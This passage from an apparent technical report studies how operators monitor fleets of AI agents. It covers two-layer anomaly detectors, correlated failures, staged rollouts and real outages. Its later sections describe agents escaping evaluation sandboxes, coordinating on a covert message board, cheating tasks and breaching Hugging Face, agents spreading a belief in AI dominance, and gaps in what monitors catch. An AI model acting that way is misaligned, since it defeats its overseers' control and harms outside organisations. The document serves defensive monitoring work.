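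If daily values follow a bell curve and nothing is wrong, this cumulative sum gives a false alarm about once every 930 days. An operator who tracked 1,000 instances separately would therefore get about one false alarm a day. Because the baseline is fixed, legitimate changes such as a new fare policy or model version will also trigger alarms. The airline can replace the baseline after each reviewed change and require a person to approve the replacement.

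Removing only sessions that someone has confirmed were bad from the baseline is safer than removing every unusual session, which makes the baseline too narrow. If the airline discards every session more than two standard deviations from the mean, the standard deviation of the remaining sessions is 12% smaller. At the next update, more ordinary sessions count as unusual, and the airline discards those too.

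A detector that scores one session at a time can miss misbehavior when no single session looks unusual. Chu describes attacks in which each action is permitted and only the combination does harm, and others that plant something in an agent's memory weeks before it has any effect. The airline could also total each instance's activity over a month and record which session wrote each memory entry, so that staff can trace a bad refund to its source. Comparing instances with one another helps against sudden changes, but not if the whole fleet drifts together.

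### How Google's two-layer detector works

Reading every session closely would be expensive, so some systems use a cheap test to choose which sessions to read. Google has offered one such system, Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview since September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* and Pogorelec's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026) describe how it works:

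1. The agent's software exports its logs and traces, including prompts and responses, to the customer's storage on Google's cloud.
2. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan all the sessions and pick out the unusual ones.
3. A language model reads each unusual session and judges whether the agent was doing legitimate work. Google's documentation adds a further layer that examines individual tool calls and their parameters.
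4. If the system finds a problem, it sends the customer a severity level, an explanation in plain language and recommended actions.

Google gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool, starting from a different item each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalog. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule. A check for identical calls wouldn't flag them, because the arguments change each time, but a statistical test can flag how many there are. A model can then read the session for signs of the user's purpose, since an employee counting stock and a competitor copying the catalog could produce the same calls.

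The built-in detectors cover four risks from a list by OWASP, a nonprofit organization for software security: misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, failures that spread between agents, and agents that abandon their assigned role. Another detector covers excessive use of resources. Google is also working on letting customers describe their own anomalies in ordinary language and test the resulting rules on past traffic. The airline could then define a refund larger than the original fare as an anomaly, which a general detector would not be designed to catch.

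The system works separately from the agents, so it doesn't slow them down, but it can't stop an action before it happens. Its checks for wasted tokens run about two minutes behind the conversation, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*. A hijacked instance that issues a refund every 15 seconds could issue eight in that time. The airline would still need a check before paying large refunds.

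Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a separate service that looks for attacks in the environment where an agent runs, such as malicious programs or attempts to escape the container that isolates the agent. The two services complement each other because an intruder's program may never appear in the agent's own trace.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose the airline's fleet handles a million sessions, of which 10 are bad. If the fleet runs a thousand ten-minute conversations at once, it handles that many in about a week. The first layer catches 90% of the bad sessions and flags 1% of the rest, so it passes on 9 bad sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. The second layer keeps 95% of the bad sessions it reads and 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves, on average, 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 true alerts and 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 false ones.

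The formula for a single detector extends to two layers. With *b* as the base rate, *d*₁ and *d*₂ as the layers' detection rates, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ as their false-alarm rates, the share of final alerts that are real is

*b* × *d*₁ × *d*₂ / (*b* × *d*₁ × *d*₂ + (1 − *b*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂) ≈ 4%.

About one alert in 24 is real, compared with one in 1,100 after the first layer alone. The table compares this design with three alternatives.

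| Design | Sessions the model reads | Bad sessions found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | None | 9 | 10,000 |
| Model reads everything | 1,000,000 | 9.5 | 20,000 |
| Both layers | About 10,000 | 8.55 | 200 |
| Both layers, with a looser first layer (catches 99%, flags 5%) | About 50,000 | 9.4 | 1,000 |

The first layer mainly saves money. If a session contains 20,000 tokens and the model costs $2 per million tokens, reading every session would cost $40,000 a week, while reading only the flagged ones would cost about $400. It also limits detection, because the second layer cannot catch a bad session it never reads. If an attacker learned to imitate ordinary traffic and the first layer caught only half of the bad sessions, the final number caught would fall to 4.75, however good the model was.

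The calculation also assumes that the model's 2% false-alarm rate holds for the sessions it reads. These sessions are harmless but strange, such as a travel agent canceling 60 bookings after a storm, and the model may be most likely to misclassify them. At a 10% false-alarm rate, 1,000 false alerts would remain instead of 200. The airline should therefore measure the second layer's false-alarm rate on sessions that the first layer has flagged, not on ordinary ones.

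### Ranking alerts by severity

Staff who spend ten minutes on each of 209 weekly alerts need about 35 hours, nearly a full-time job. They also need to know which alerts to read first. Partnership on AI proposes judging an agent by the stakes of its actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what its design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

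Google Cloud says its findings can include a severity level and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The airline could multiply the confidence score by the possible loss. A finding with a confidence of 0.9 that an instance wasted $5 of tokens would then count for $4.50. A finding with a confidence of 0.2 that an instance leaked a customer list, at a cost of $100,000, would count for $20,000 and go to the top of the list. This only works if the scores match reality. If alerts have an average score of 0.5 but only 4% are real, the scores are far too high.

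In their June 2026 study, Boston and colleagues measured how much a severity ranking can reduce the reading staff have to do. They adapted four levels from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic finding halts automated processing, and a person must review a critical one before anyone relies on the result. Staff review only a sample of marginal findings, and software handles negligible ones.

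The monitors produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs. The ranking sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, so people had 43 times fewer findings to review. But 220 of the 243 came from a single check, which compared the number of documents in a run with the number the agents had processed. The test simulator had mistakenly counted hidden files that macOS creates, so it expected 20 documents instead of 10 and the check failed in every run. The other 23 critical findings were for runs in which the agents extracted unusually little information from the documents.

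The ranking also put one of the system's most basic defects among the findings that nobody had to read. One check produced 10,057 of the marginal findings, about 46 in every run, because the agents treated every document as an invoice. Each finding was minor, but together they revealed a fault that affected all the work. Boston and colleagues recognized the defect because the number of findings hardly varied between runs. An operator can recognize such defects by grouping identical alerts and ranking each group as a whole.

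The study doesn't show that a severity ranking puts the most harmful cases first. The errors the researchers planted didn't change the findings, so there were no detected errors to rank. The researchers also ranked by severity alone, because estimating how likely a failure is to recur, or how much of the system it would affect and for how long, requires data from real use.

### How well monitoring has worked in tests

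Few tests report both how many bad cases a monitor finds and how often it raises a false alarm. Advani's results on false reports of success let us estimate both. When the word-frequency classifier flagged 10% of conversations, half of its alerts were wrong, so it must have flagged about 5% of the conversations without a false report of success. The best AI judge did barely better than flagging 10% of conversations at random.

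| Test | Bad cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: comparing a harness's record with an outside ledger | 28 of 28 | 0 of 84 |
| Advani: word-frequency classifier | 72% | About 5% of other conversations |
| Advani: best AI judge | 13% | Almost 10% of other conversations |
| Google: detectors including the one for wasted tokens | 76% | No more than before on demanding, legitimate work |
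| Boston and colleagues: monitors on an early-stage system | Planted errors had no visible effect | Findings in every run, with or without planted errors |

Google's figure comes from simulated reviews of legal documents. Some sessions were routine, some were demanding but legitimate, and some deliberately wasted tokens, for example by making the assistant rewrite its last answer repeatedly. Pogorelec reports that adding the new detector raised the share of wasteful sessions caught from 29% to 76%. It added no false alarms in the demanding sessions, but this result only compares it with the earlier detectors and doesn't give the overall false-alarm rate. If Google had tested 100 demanding sessions, for instance, the detector could still add false alarms in up to 3% of such sessions in real use.

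These tests looked for different faults, so they can't be ranked. The best result came from comparing two records of the same events, which requires no judgment about what is normal. The weaker results came from using a program to recognize bad work by its appearance. Faults were much more common in most of these tests than they would be in a healthy fleet. If 10 sessions in a million were bad, a monitor with Advani's detection and false-alarm rates would find about 7 of them and raise roughly 54,000 false alarms, so it could serve as a first layer at most.

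Slow attacks, which build up across sessions, are a larger gap. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for them. Without one, nobody can give a comparable detection rate for an agent whose memory was poisoned weeks earlier.

### Reading content and protecting privacy

Google's detector needs the text of prompts and responses, and it doesn't list an agent as available for monitoring if the agent's records lack that text. The Agent Status Protocol, by contrast, never transmits it. OpenTelemetry makes the text optional and warns that it is likely to contain personal data. Google Cloud's *Monitoring and Observability* describes traces that record only metadata by default, with an optional plugin for detailed content.

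Monitoring data that excludes the text agents read and write is enough to detect many operational faults. Google Cloud's *Set up monitoring* lists request counts, response times, and processor and memory use among its built-in measures. Together with tool names and token counts, these can reveal a blocked instance, a loop or a sudden rise in refunds. They can't show that an email contains another customer's passport number, or that an instance made 60 cancellations because of a hidden instruction. Token counts also can't distinguish a lawyer's long contract review from pages of text that nobody will read.

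A log of every conversation would give an intruder the names, travel dates and payment disputes of all the airline's customers. It would also let employees read conversations they have no reason to see. Leaving out the text reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, since a record that a customer used a tool for bereavement fares still suggests that someone close to them has died. A monitor that tracks when people use agents can also be used to watch staff.

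The two-layer design allows a compromise in which the first layer runs on data without content and the second reads the text of only the flagged sessions. In the earlier example, about 990,000 of the million conversations would go unread. The airline would still have to keep all the text until the first layer had finished, which could take only minutes. If it then deleted the unflagged text, it would lose evidence it needs to investigate an attack that took weeks, so it has to decide how long to keep that text for such investigations.

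The airline can also record a few facts from each tool call without keeping the conversation, such as the refund amount, the original fare and an email recipient's domain. A rule could then flag a refund larger than the fare, or 40 emails to a domain that no instance has written to before, without anyone reading a customer's message. The airline would still need the text of the conversation to find out why the instance did it.

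## Correlated failures across copies of the same agent

Because the airline's instances share a model, a prompt and tools, one bad change can make hundreds of them fail together. Failures are correlated if they occur together more often than independent faults would. When failures rise, the operator has to judge whether the rise is unusual and then find what the failing instances have in common.

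### What the copies share

The table gives examples from the airline's fleet.

| Shared component | Example of a fault | Instances at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Host machine | The disk fills up | 20 |
| Prompt version | A new instruction makes the model skip a fare check | All that have the new version |
| Tool | The booking system returns fares in the wrong currency | All that look up bookings |
| Credential | A certificate expires | All that use it |
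| Model | The model misreads a refund rule | 1,000 |
| Provider | The provider's login system fails | 1,000 |
| Monitoring software | A faulty update crashes the host machines | 1,000 |

OpenAI's login system failed on November 21, 2026. According to the company's account, summarized in *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026), maintenance on the authentication database made both copies that handle read requests fail at once. A second copy protects against independent faults, but the same maintenance affected both. The outage lasted 211 minutes, and at its peak 75% of requests to ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed.

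Such outages are common and usually have ordinary causes. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine reported between November 12 and 17, 2026, at organizations including Microsoft, Anthropic and JPMorgan Chase. None of the reports described an attack, though some investigations were still at an early stage.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

The airline could split its fleet between models from two providers. If one provider had an outage, half the instances would keep working. The split would protect the airline less well against wrong answers, because different models often make the same mistakes.

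*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Two closely related models from Meta agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, so copies of a single model probably agree about as often.

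Later studies found similar overlaps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

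These overlaps matter if the airline uses a second model to check refunds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both accept one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

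If each model accepts 20% of unjustified refund claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of these claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. The airline may therefore gain more from an accurate checker than from one made by a different company.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open-weight models. Using a simple detector that read the models' internal activity, they measured an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, and with another type of detector it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

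### When 40 failures are not unusual

Suppose each of the airline's 1,000 instances has a 1% chance of failing in any given hour, so the airline expects 10 failures an hour. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1. An hour with 40 failures would then be 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would practically never happen by chance.

Even a weak correlation changes this conclusion. For *n* instances with failure probability *p*, the variance of the total is the sum of *n* individual variances, each *p*(1 − *p*), and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *ρ* is the average correlation between two instances. This gives

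variance = *np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With *ρ* = 0.01, the factor on the right is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. The standard deviation grows to 10.4, so 40 failures are only 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation between instances | Variance factor | Standard deviation | Deviations from the mean at 40 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
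| 0.01 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 51.0 | 22.5 | 1.3 |

The factor grows with the size of the fleet. In a trial with 20 instances, a correlation of 0.01 gives a factor of only 1.19, so the airline would probably not notice the correlation until it ran many more instances.

Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the number of independent instances that would provide as much information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine AI models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

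An operator therefore has to measure the fleet's normal correlation before deciding how many failures are too many. It can estimate this from hourly failure counts over a few weeks without known incidents. If the counts average 10 and have a standard deviation of 10.4, their variance is about 11 times the 9.9 expected if 1,000 agents failed independently. Subtracting 1 from this ratio and dividing by 999 gives a correlation of about 0.01. Including hours with major outages raises the estimate and makes the alarm less sensitive. Failures may also vary with the time of day, in which case each hour of the day needs its own average.

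The standard deviation still doesn't show how often 40 or more failures occur in an hour. If the hourly counts followed a bell curve, a count that high, at least 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, would occur about once every three weeks. But suppose the failure rate is 0.77% in 19 hours out of 20 and 5.3% in the remaining hour, perhaps because the booking system is overloaded. The average rate would still be about 1% and the correlation about 0.01, but 40 or more failures would occur about once a day. The airline should check its own records for how often large counts occurred.

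Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, similarly found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be from 3% to 8%, but Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails at once.

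### Tracing failures to a shared cause

An average correlation of 0.01 can also come from a strong correlation within small groups. In a fleet of 1,000 instances with 20 on each host, if instances on the same host have a correlation of 0.5 and all others have none, the fleet-wide average is 0.5 × 19/999, or about 0.01. Forty failures might then mean that two hosts have stopped. The operator can check by comparing cohorts, which are groups of instances that share something, such as a host.

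*Agent Fleet Observability*, a practitioner's guide from tianpan.co, recommends splitting failure rates by prompt version, model version, tool and user group. An overall error rate of 2% gives an engineer little to act on. It is much more useful to know that web search errors have risen eightfold in 15 minutes among agents using one prompt version.

Suppose the airline gave a new prompt to two instances on each host and then had an hour with 40 failures. It might find the following:

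| Cohort | Instances | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| Old prompt | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Issued a refund that hour | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Issued no refund | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| Host with the most failures | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The new prompt is the likely cause, and the refund tool makes no difference. The three failures on one host could easily be chance, because if 40 failures fell on instances at random, about two of the 50 hosts would have three or more. Splitting the fleet in many ways always produces a few cohorts that look bad by chance. If the airline had instead put the new prompt on every instance of five hosts, it could not tell a bad prompt from a fault in those hosts.

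The next step is to compare when the failures started with a log of recent changes. This is harder when several changes overlap. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes that harmed Claude Code. On March 4, it lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced the bug that made sessions lose their earlier reasoning, and on April 16, it added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

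Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so comparing those sessions with others might have exposed it sooner. A change log is more useful if it records which instances and sessions received each change, including experiments.

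If every instance has the same defect, no cohort is free of it, but the number of findings may vary unusually little. In the study by Boston and colleagues, the standard deviation of the number of findings was 2% of the mean for the checks that picked up the invoice defect. It was 125% for checks that compared runs with one another, because the problems they found depended on how each run went.

### What the timing of failures can reveal

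If many instances start failing at the same time, something they all depend on has probably broken. At 10 failures an hour, the airline expects 0.08 failures in any 30 seconds, so 10 independent failures in that time would be practically impossible. If one instance fails first, followed by the instances that receive its messages and then by the instances they write to, the cause may be contagion.

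A shared fault can also appear gradually. A bad update that reaches 50 hosts one at a time looks like an infection spreading between machines. The operator can distinguish the two by checking whether the failures follow the order of the update or the path of messages between agents. Conversely, an infection that spreads through the fleet in 5 seconds may look like a shared fault that hit every instance at once if instances send heartbeats every 10 seconds and the monitor waits 25 seconds before marking one as silent.

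Some monitoring software automatically tests whether behavior changes spread between agents. Nomotic's *Fleet Drift Scopes* describes a program that uses a map of which agents read which others' output. When an agent's behavior changes, the program checks whether the agents that read its output also changed soon afterwards, by default within 60 seconds. A window that short would miss slow attacks through an agent's memory.

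### How instructions spread between agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas and goals can spread through a group of agents by persuasion. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief and the aim of spreading it. This agent could only send messages to the others. At the end, another model read each agent's memory file and judged whether the agent had adopted the belief. Some of the beliefs tested were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the idea that AI should dominate humans.

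Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. A belief in AI dominance spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the affected Gemini agents left their assigned work and made changes meant to preserve the belief, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Beliefs spread much less often when the first agent could reach the others only through an intermediary.

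The researchers also ran long chains in which two agents met briefly, then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. Some ideas survived ten such meetings. If an idea has a 20% chance of being passed on at each contact, each agent carrying it has to reach more than five others for it to keep spreading. Many ideas changed as agents rephrased them, sometimes until little of the original was left, but agents still tended to pass them on. A search for identical text across the fleet's traces could therefore miss later cases.

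Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's prompt made the agent almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and that agents without a task of their own are more susceptible than busy ones.

The airline's instances don't send messages to each other, but one could leave a note in a booking record that another reads later. Instructions could also come from outside the airline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a compromise can start in another organization's agents and reach an operator's fleet along a path the operator can't see or control. The airline would see only its own part of the chain, so the first of its instances to change would look like the origin.

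### Small changes in a common direction

A shared fault may change each instance too little to trigger an alert against its own baseline. In an example from Nomotic, 50 agents each have an alert threshold of 0.20 on a measure of behavioral change. If 40 of them drift by 0.15, no alert goes off. The program therefore also averages all the agents' behavior and compares the result with a baseline for the fleet. With the default fleet threshold of 0.15, it would still miss the drift in this example, because if the other ten agents do not change, the average can move by at most 40/50 × 0.15 = 0.12.

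Another method tests whether many agents have changed in the same direction. The operator lists each instance's changes as a row of numbers, called a vector. In this example, the numbers are in standard deviations from the instance's own baseline:

| Instance | Average refund | Emails per case | Conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| B | +0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| C | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

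None of these changes would trigger an alert on its own. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is 0.97 for A and B, and −0.92 for A and C. If hundreds of instances resemble A and B, the operator should look for a common cause, such as a new model version. By default, Nomotic's program raises an alert when at least three agents with a similarity above 0.7 drift within five minutes of each other.

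The comparison needs the sign of each change as well as its size. With sizes alone, A and C would have a similarity of 0.98, although one pays larger refunds than before and the other smaller ones. Nomotic measures drift with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which shows how far two distributions differ but not in which direction. If Nomotic's vectors contain only these divergences, it could group agents that have changed in opposite ways.

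Normal correlation between instances also affects this test. Suppose a new model version raises the average refund by $2, and each instance's daily average normally varies with a standard deviation of $20. If the instances vary independently, the average across 1,000 instances has a standard deviation of $20/√1,000 ≈ $0.63, so a $2 rise is 3.2 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.01 between instances, the standard deviation is $2.10, and the rise is within the normal range.

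### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, millions of computers crashed because of an update to CrowdStrike's sensor, a program the security company installs on customers' machines to monitor them for attacks. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

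According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a type of detection rule with 21 input fields in February 2024, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The tests and the first rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed to read it. A rule released on July 19 required a specific value there. The sensor tried to read a value that did not exist, and because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed. A separate program that checked new rules was also designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

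The pattern of crashes pointed to a shared cause. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The fault could affect only Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes. An operator who saw thousands of sensors stop reporting might have suspected an attack, but comparing operating systems and sensor versions would have suggested otherwise.

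Withdrawing the rule protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the remaining loss was within the normal range.

Customers could already keep some machines one or two sensor versions behind, but this did not help because CrowdStrike delivered detection rules separately and sent them to all customers at once. The airline could make the same mistake if it tested new agent software carefully but changed prompts, tool descriptions or monitoring rules across the whole fleet in one step.

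### Staged rollouts and held-back cohorts

In a staged rollout, an operator applies a change to a few instances, checks them, and then extends it to successively larger groups. After the outage, CrowdStrike adopted this method for detection rules, with a waiting period after each stage to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install new rules.

The necessary size of a stage depends on the fault. If a change crashes every instance, 10 instances are enough to reveal it within minutes. But suppose a new prompt raises the hourly failure rate from 1% to 3%. Ten instances would average 0.3 failures in an hour instead of 0.1, a difference too small to detect reliably. A hundred instances running for four hours would average 12 failures instead of 4. If failures are independent and the airline stops the rollout at nine or more, it would catch this change about 84% of the time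 and stop a harmless change about 2% of the time.

Detecting small losses of quality requires much larger tests. Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that showed a 3% drop. If the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, an operator would need to run about 2,900 tasks with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic has since promised longer observation periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

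The airline can also keep, say, 100 instances on the old version after the rollout. If a snowstorm doubles the number of difficult cases, it affects both versions, so any difference between them still shows the effect of the change. Comparing instances in the same hour, rather than this week with last week, removes much of the normal correlation. The held-back instances don't help if the provider changes the model for all instances at once. In that case, the airline would need a fixed model version, if the provider offers one, or a few instances that use another provider.

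When a change fixes a security flaw, instances that have not yet received it remain vulnerable. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former security officials and others that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of outages. Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency have told Congress that such fixes led to recent outages. But of the nine incidents on Hochstein's list, only the agency's own was explicitly reported as linked to this work. For an urgent fix, the airline could shorten each stage to a few minutes, which would still catch a change that crashes every instance.

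### Automatic responses that worsen an outage

Automatic responses designed for one failed instance, such as retries, can do harm when hundreds fail together. Suppose 75% of requests to a provider fail, as at the peak of OpenAI's outage, and each instance tries every call up to four times. The average call then takes 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ ≈ 2.7 attempts, so the fleet sends 2.7 times as many requests as usual. If other customers' agents do the same, the extra traffic can prolong the outage.

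Automatic replacement can reduce capacity. During the AWS outage of October 2025, failed health checks caused AWS to shut down some of Lambda's internal machines while it still had trouble starting new ones. Parts of Lambda ran short of machines, and engineers had to limit incoming work. Health check results that alternated between passing and failing also overloaded the health-checking system, which delayed its checks and triggered more automatic removals. The airline's monitor should therefore confirm that a replacement works before it shuts down an instance that may still be serving a customer.

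Automatic programs can also interfere with each other. The AWS outage began with programs that update the network addresses of the DynamoDB database. One of them checked that its set of addresses was the newest, but it was running late, and by the time it applied that set, it overwrote a newer one. Another program then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no addresses.

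AI agents that manage computer systems could cause similar failures. In the opinion article *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Joe Vaccaro of Cisco imagines three agents responding to a slow database. One adds capacity, another removes it to save money, and a third sends more traffic through the database. Two minutes later the database is down, although each agent did what its designers intended and no log contains an error. An operator could reduce this risk by letting only one agent at a time change a given system.

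The airline's limit on how many instances a monitor may kill should also cover restarts. It might allow 20 in ten minutes, enough to handle the loss of one host. If more instances failed, the monitor would stop restarting them and show staff the failure rates by cohort. If the cause were a faulty prompt, restarted instances would load it again, so staff would restore the old one. During a provider outage, staff could hold new requests and direct customers to human employees. If instructions were spreading through notes in booking records, staff would pause the affected instances and block access to those notes before restarting anything.

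## Which signals appeared in the agent incidents of 2026

Three incidents in 2026 show how liveness and anomaly signals worked outside planned tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. From May to July, agents used a public German wiki as a message board. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sending a false tip to the police. Most of the agents were in training, evaluation or internal use rather than serving customers.

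Companies may switch off safeguards for agents they are testing, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often a customer's agents would misbehave. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its agents ran without the system prompts, safety filters and automatic reviews it uses in its products. When the company later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same evaluation, it found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The incidents are better evidence of which warnings existed, who saw them and how they responded.

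### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the evaluation, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. They were supposed to work separately, but they shared this store, and many used the same credential for it.

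The trouble began on May 12, before the evaluation, when an agent in training left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file it needed for its task. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after an outage, which also erased the messages. But on July 8, agents working on ExploitGym found another way to leave messages.

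METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 had used it and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

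Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check their methods and reject the answers. They looked for data on Hugging Face to learn how the program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production servers. They ran their first command there at 16:07, and by early July 12 they had administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during this period, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

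These counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Their data also left out a small part of the studied agents' communication.

### The warnings before and after the breach

The table gives the main signals. The last column counts from July 11, when the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers.

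| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response | Days from the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to Artifactory, the first known case | Investigators, afterwards | None at the time | 82 before |
| May 12 | First note asking other agents for help | Investigators, afterwards | None at the time | 60 before |
| About May 26 | Message-board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | No effective escalation | About 46 before |
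| June 27 | Alert about a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections | OpenAI's on-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym but let the run continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | Alert after Artifactory stopped working | OpenAI's incident responders | They found the intrusion into Artifactory and rebuilt it | 6 before |
| By July 13 | Several anomaly signals that together suggested an intrusion | Hugging Face's security team | It cut off the agents' network access | 2 after |
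| July 19 | Alert about unusual requests involving Artifactory's access roles | OpenAI's security team | It began stopping ExploitGym runs | 8 after |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They linked their two investigations | 9 after |

The alert on June 27 was the clearest missed chance. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the port sweep to agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. But they misjudged how serious this was, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

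A week later, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable, an ordinary liveness failure. While restoring the service, responders discovered that an intruder had administrator access to Artifactory, which nine days of other monitoring had not revealed. Agents had in fact held that access since June 26. The responders revoked credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the company that makes Artifactory.

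The team in May and the June responders had both seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and an agent reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

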